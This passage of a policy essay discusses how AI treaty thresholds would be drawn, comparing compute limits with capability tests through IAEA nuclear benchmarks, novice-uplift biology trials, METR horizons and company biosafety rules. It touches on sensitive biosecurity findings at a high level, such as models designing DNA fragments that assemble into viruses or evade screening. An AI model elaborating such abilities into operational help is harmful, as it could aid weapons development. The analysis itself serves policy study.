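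An expert group proposed the figures in 1977 as provisional guidelines, according to Cochran (2005) in *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, and the IAEA still uses them. Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”* that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium because it assumes a different adversary. He adds that adopting that figure would require the IAEA to inspect about twice as often, so any change is a political matter for an agency that is short of money.

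The choice of level also depends on how accurately inspectors can measure. Cochran and Paine imagine a fuel plant where 15 kilograms of plutonium get stuck in the equipment each year and operators can measure this residue to within 10 per cent. After five years the possible error is 7.5 kilograms, just under the official significant quantity. If the significant quantity were 1 kilogram, the error would exceed it within the first year, and inspectors would have to demand that the plant shut down for cleaning. The IAEA also has conventions for accuracy, with targets set out in its *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022).

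Even the quantity measured is partly a choice. Arms Control Wonk (2012), an arms control blog, describes another IAEA measure, the "effective kilogram", which multiplies the weight of uranium by the square of its enrichment. Both 125 kilograms of uranium at 20 per cent enrichment and 28 kilograms at 90 per cent contain about 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or one significant quantity. In effective kilograms, however, the first counts as 5 and the second as about 23, which better reflects how much harder it is to make a bomb from the less enriched uranium.

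Significant quantities are therefore conventional in all three respects, but physics limits the disagreement about them. The official figure for plutonium and its critics' figure differ by a factor of eight, whereas the compute thresholds that Scholefield and colleagues collected differ by a factor of ten thousand. Mistakes in setting significant quantities also matter less. These quantities determine how closely the IAEA inspects, and a state that secretly diverts 7 kilograms of plutonium is still breaking its obligations. A capability threshold in a treaty might determine which models are legal, so a developer could legally build a model just below it.

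### What "substantial help to novices" leaves open

If a treaty prohibited any model that gave "substantial help to novices in making a biological weapon", the parties would have to make many further choices before anyone could test a model against those words. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) shows what these choices are. It reports the most thorough laboratory test so far, a randomised trial with 153 participants held in Massachusetts between June and August 2025.

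Half the participants could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Everyone worked alone on five harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

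| Choice | In the trial | A defensible alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Who is a novice? | Someone with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience | Someone with no scientific education |
| Help compared with what? | The internet without AI | The internet with existing open-weight models |
| What stands in for making a weapon? | Separate harmless tasks in an equipped laboratory | One continuous project that includes obtaining equipment and materials |
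| Which system? | General-purpose models | Agents connected to specialist biological tools |
| How much time and training? | Eight weeks, after four hours' training in using AI | A year, with expert training in using AI |
| What counts as success? | Completing all three core tasks | Getting further, or finishing sooner |
| Whose results count? | Everyone assigned to a group | Only those who attended nearly every session |
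| How much help is substantial? | No figure set | Twice the success rate |
| How sure must testers be? | A 5 per cent significance level | More likely than not |

Most of these choices have no single right answer. For example, testing general-purpose models alone is simpler, but Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that agents and biological tools may have abilities together that testers would miss by examining each separately. A treaty that covered only models would have to specify whose tools testers should connect to them.

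### One trial, several verdicts

On the trial's main measure, the models didn't help. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Other reasonable readings of the trial are less reassuring.

In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group and 55.3 per cent of the internet group succeeded. If the models had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap at least that large 5.9 per cent of the time, just above the usual 5 per cent limit for a significant result. Among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the success rates were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, and chance would have produced a gap at least that large 2.5 per cent of the time. If a treaty used this task and the usual limit, the result would therefore depend on whether participants who attended fewer sessions were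 counted.

The AI group also got further through the tasks. When Hong and colleagues divided them into 22 steps, a larger share of that group had completed 21 of them. In an analysis planned after the trial, they combined all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Whether AI helps substantially then depends on how large an increase counts as "substantial". If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true factor is above 1.25 is about 63 per cent, falling to 41 per cent for 1.5 and 13 per cent for 2.

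Testing people on computer tasks instead of laboratory work changes the verdict much more. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology questions and programming problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). This study and the laboratory study used some of the same models. A treaty that set its threshold at a doubling of novices' performance would ban those models on this evidence and probably allow them on the laboratory evidence.

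The laboratory trial is the better guide to whether someone could make a weapon, because a person who knows the answers may still contaminate the cells. But it is weak evidence that the models were safe. So few people finished that Hong and colleagues estimate the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Raising that to 90 per cent would take about 440 people in each group by the standard formula, nearly six times as many as it had. Testers would also have to repeat the trial for newer models, which may be better at helping beginners in conversation. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices using them, so the novices weren't getting all the help available.

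Rival governments would be especially likely to dispute a pass mark that was changed after a trial. Hong and colleagues set the mark for the virus-making task at 10¹¹ copies of the virus's genome per millilitre, then lowered it to 2 × 10¹⁰ after the trial ended because participants had received too little DNA to reach the original figure. They didn't yet know who had used AI, so they couldn't have favoured either group. But a government whose model was judged dangerous under the new mark, and wouldn't have been under the old one, might not accept that explanation.

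### Half the time or four times in five

A similar choice affects METR's published time horizons. On METR's earlier set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate and 27 minutes at 80 per cent. Both figures come from the same attempts at the same tasks. METR fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to task length, then reads off the length at the chosen success rate.

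A treaty with a one-hour threshold would ban the model if it used the 50 per cent success rate, but allow it if it used the 80 per cent rate. Assuming METR's usual S-shaped curve, the two figures imply that the model would complete about 71 per cent of hour-long tasks. That rate describes the model's performance, but negotiators would still have to judge whether it is high enough to be dangerous.

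The danger can guide the choice, as it can for the success rate in the specimen clause. A rate of 50 per cent or less suits hacking, where attackers can easily retry, and 80 per cent or more suits tasks where failure has serious consequences for the attacker. This is an advantage over choosing between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, where the numbers themselves give no reason to prefer one. But the danger only narrows the choice to a range, and the parties would still have to pick a point in it.

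### How companies draw the same line

Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes how six leading AI developers defined dangerous help with biological weapons as of May 2025. All six consider whether a model significantly helps people with limited expertise to obtain, make or use biological threats. Their agreement is some evidence that the choice of what to measure isn't arbitrary, although the six belong to the same association and can read each other's rules.

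The companies agree much less about the details. OpenAI's "High" level covered meaningful help to novices compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's first threshold, CBRN-3 (short for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), covered significant help compared with online resources from 2023, and assumed that the attacker had funding and up to a year. ChatGPT came out between those two dates, so only Anthropic's baseline could include help from an early chatbot.

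The companies also described attackers differently. OpenAI defined a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Microsoft called someone with a science or engineering education "medium-skilled" and had a separate category for the low-skilled. At the next level up, OpenAI's "Critical" covered a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could make a biological threat from start to finish without human help. Anthropic's CBRN-4 covered substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. A model that helped one expert create a new pathogen could therefore reach OpenAI's highest level without reaching Anthropic's.

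The association acknowledges that developers must use their own judgement about what "significant" means, and recommends using the shared threshold mainly to decide whether a model needs more assessment or safeguards. Loose wording does less harm for this purpose than in a ban, because a company that is unsure can run another test or add a safeguard, while two governments arguing about a ban have no similarly easy way to resolve their disagreement.

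### What goes into a FLOP total

Compute figures also depend on choices of procedure, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute acknowledges that more work is needed to define how to count FLOP. For example, a sparse model uses only some of its parameters on each token. One with 60 billion parameters might use 10 billion per token and train on 14 trillion tokens, including 2 trillion written by a larger model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. The table compares five ways of counting the FLOP for this example under a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP.

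| What the parties count | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Six operations per token for each parameter in use | 8.4 × 10²³ | Legal |
| The same, plus calculations repeated to save memory | 1.12 × 10²⁴ | Banned |
| The first total, plus the larger model's writing | 1.24 × 10²⁴ | Banned |
| All of the above | 1.52 × 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Six operations per token for every parameter, used or not | 5.04 × 10²⁴ | Banned |

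The last row applies the rule of thumb for dense models to a sparse model, so it counts operations that never happen. A careful drafter would avoid this error, but would still have to decide whether to include later fine-tuning and abandoned training runs, and whether an operation on 8-bit numbers should count as much as one on 16-bit numbers.

Counting rules, like the rules for a laboratory trial, can therefore change whether a system is regulated. But the first four totals differ by less than a factor of two, and the parties could settle the rules once in an annex. Two accountants with the same honest records would then get the same answer, while two laboratories following the same protocol might not, because their participants would differ and few would succeed. Compute thresholds are clearly less conventional in procedure than capability thresholds.

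### Whether anything justifies the level

Supporters of capability thresholds can give a reason for where they draw the line. If they propose banning a model that doubles a novice's chance of making a weapon, an opponent can argue that too few novices would try, or that they would fail at a later stage, and evidence bears on both claims. By contrast, the reasons for choosing a compute figure mostly depend on claims about capability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's case for 10²⁴ FLOP, for example, rests on what it thinks models trained with about that much compute can do.

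The institute also points out that the right figure depends on the purpose. It wants to prevent superintelligence, so in principle it would allow models somewhat better than today's. Someone worried about jobs might want a limit low enough to stop any improvement. Neither could defend their figure without describing what models above and below it can do.

Koessler and colleagues, who want a judgement of acceptable risk to inform capability thresholds, explain how to get from one to the other. A regulator models how an ability leads to harm and finds the ability at which the risk becomes too high. In a very simple model, *N* novices try to make a weapon each year, each succeeds with probability *p* without AI, and a new model multiplies that probability by *r*. When all these chances are small, the model adds about

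*N* × *p* × (*r* − 1)

to the yearly chance of an attack. Suppose *p* is 1 in 10,000 and the parties will accept at most 1 extra chance in 1,000. If ten novices try each year, the model may double their success. If a hundred try, it may raise their success by only 10 per cent.

The derivation makes the disagreement easier to discuss, but the threshold still depends on convention because nobody knows how many people would try, and the parties still have to choose the acceptable risk. Koessler and colleagues note that this choice involves weighing harms against benefits and deciding how much safety is worth paying for and how to treat uncertainty. Even mature industries use round numbers. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

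Opponents can reasonably reply that the conventions behind a capability threshold may simply be harder to see. A threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP is obviously a chosen number, whereas "substantial help" sounds like a finding, and the choices that define it end up in a technical annex. CAISI's equal weighting of five domains strongly affected its estimate of DeepSeek's lag, but few people who read the headline figure would have known about the weighting. A state could agree to a strict threshold in public and then weaken it in the annex.

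Both arguments seem right, because they concern different parts of the threshold. Capability is a less conventional quantity to measure than compute because it is closer to the harm. The level at which a capability threshold is set is also somewhat less conventional, because people can test and dispute the reasons for it. But the procedure for measuring capability is much more conventional than the one for measuring compute, and rivals would find the most to dispute there.

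### The use of an arbitrary line

A conventional threshold may still be a good one. Nothing physical changes at 150 kilotons, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's limit, but the United States and the Soviet Union disputed the size of Soviet tests, not whether 140 or 160 kilotons would have been a better limit. The INF Treaty's 500-kilometre limit was just as arbitrary, and a better reason for it would not have helped anyone determine how far the 9M729 could fly.

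A clear limit is useful because each side knows what the other expects. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining between enemies, argued that rivals who can't rely on a court tend to settle on limits that stand out, such as a river or a complete ban on poison gas. A small step across such a limit is easy to recognise, and once one side has crossed it, there may be no obvious place to stop.

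A compute limit is clear, but it stands out less than it seems to. A government that wanted to loosen a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could propose 10²⁵, an equally round number, without appearing to abandon the principle. Some capability thresholds stand out more. OpenAI's criterion that a model can make a biological threat without human help marks a difference in kind, although a threshold such as "1.4 times the success rate" is as arbitrary as any number of FLOP. Negotiators might do better to look for thresholds that mark a difference in kind, even if testing them takes longer.

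A clear line can still stop serving its purpose. The IAEA's figures have lasted nearly fifty years partly because a kilogram of plutonium hasn't become more explosive, although knowledge of bomb design has spread. The danger of a fixed number of FLOP grows much faster because algorithms improve. A treaty could safely use an arbitrary compute figure if the figure were far below the dangerous level and the parties lowered it on schedule. It would be a poor choice if the parties wanted to build systems close to the dangerous level but didn't know where that level was.

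An arbitrary figure is also little help in cases that nobody foresaw. If a treaty counted only floating-point operations and a developer learned to train models using only integers, the count would be zero. The other parties would have to appeal to the treaty's purpose, which was to prevent dangerous capabilities. Stating that purpose in the treaty would support their argument even if the legal threshold were an amount of compute.

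### How defences change what a capability means

A capability threshold doesn't drift when algorithms improve, but the same ability can become more or less dangerous as society changes. A better vaccine makes help with a particular pathogen less dangerous. Other defences can make an ability matter more. Companies that sell DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, but according to *AI and Biological Risk*, an analysis on the Alignment Forum, the DNA is already so easy to obtain that AI adds little new risk at this step. If regulation closed the gaps in screening, a model that could get around the screening would matter much more.

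According to the same analysis, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested Anthropic's models and found that they could design DNA fragments that assembled into dangerous viruses, or fragments that evaded screening, but not fragments that did both. The ability to design fragments that assemble into viruses might be enough for an attacker when screening is weak, but an attacker facing strong screening would need fragments that do both. A treaty drafted today could reasonably restrict the first ability, and one drafted after screening improved might restrict the ability to design fragments that do both.

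If testers compare each new model with whatever is already available, the standard rises with every release. Three models in a row could each multiply a novice's success by 1.4 compared with the one before. None would reach a threshold set at doubling the novice's success, although together they would multiply it by about 2.7. Comparing every model with the resources of a fixed year, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, prevents this. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a fixed year may become too rigid as other risks and resources change.

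A treaty should probably use a fixed comparison with a scheduled review, because a moving comparison would let dangerous ability build up in steps too small to break the rule. The review would be partly political. A country with good hospitals and strict DNA screening could tolerate a more capable model than a country without them, and would have a commercial reason to ask for a looser threshold. For a pathogen that spreads across borders, the parties would have to set the threshold for the country with the weakest defences, or pay to improve that country's defences.
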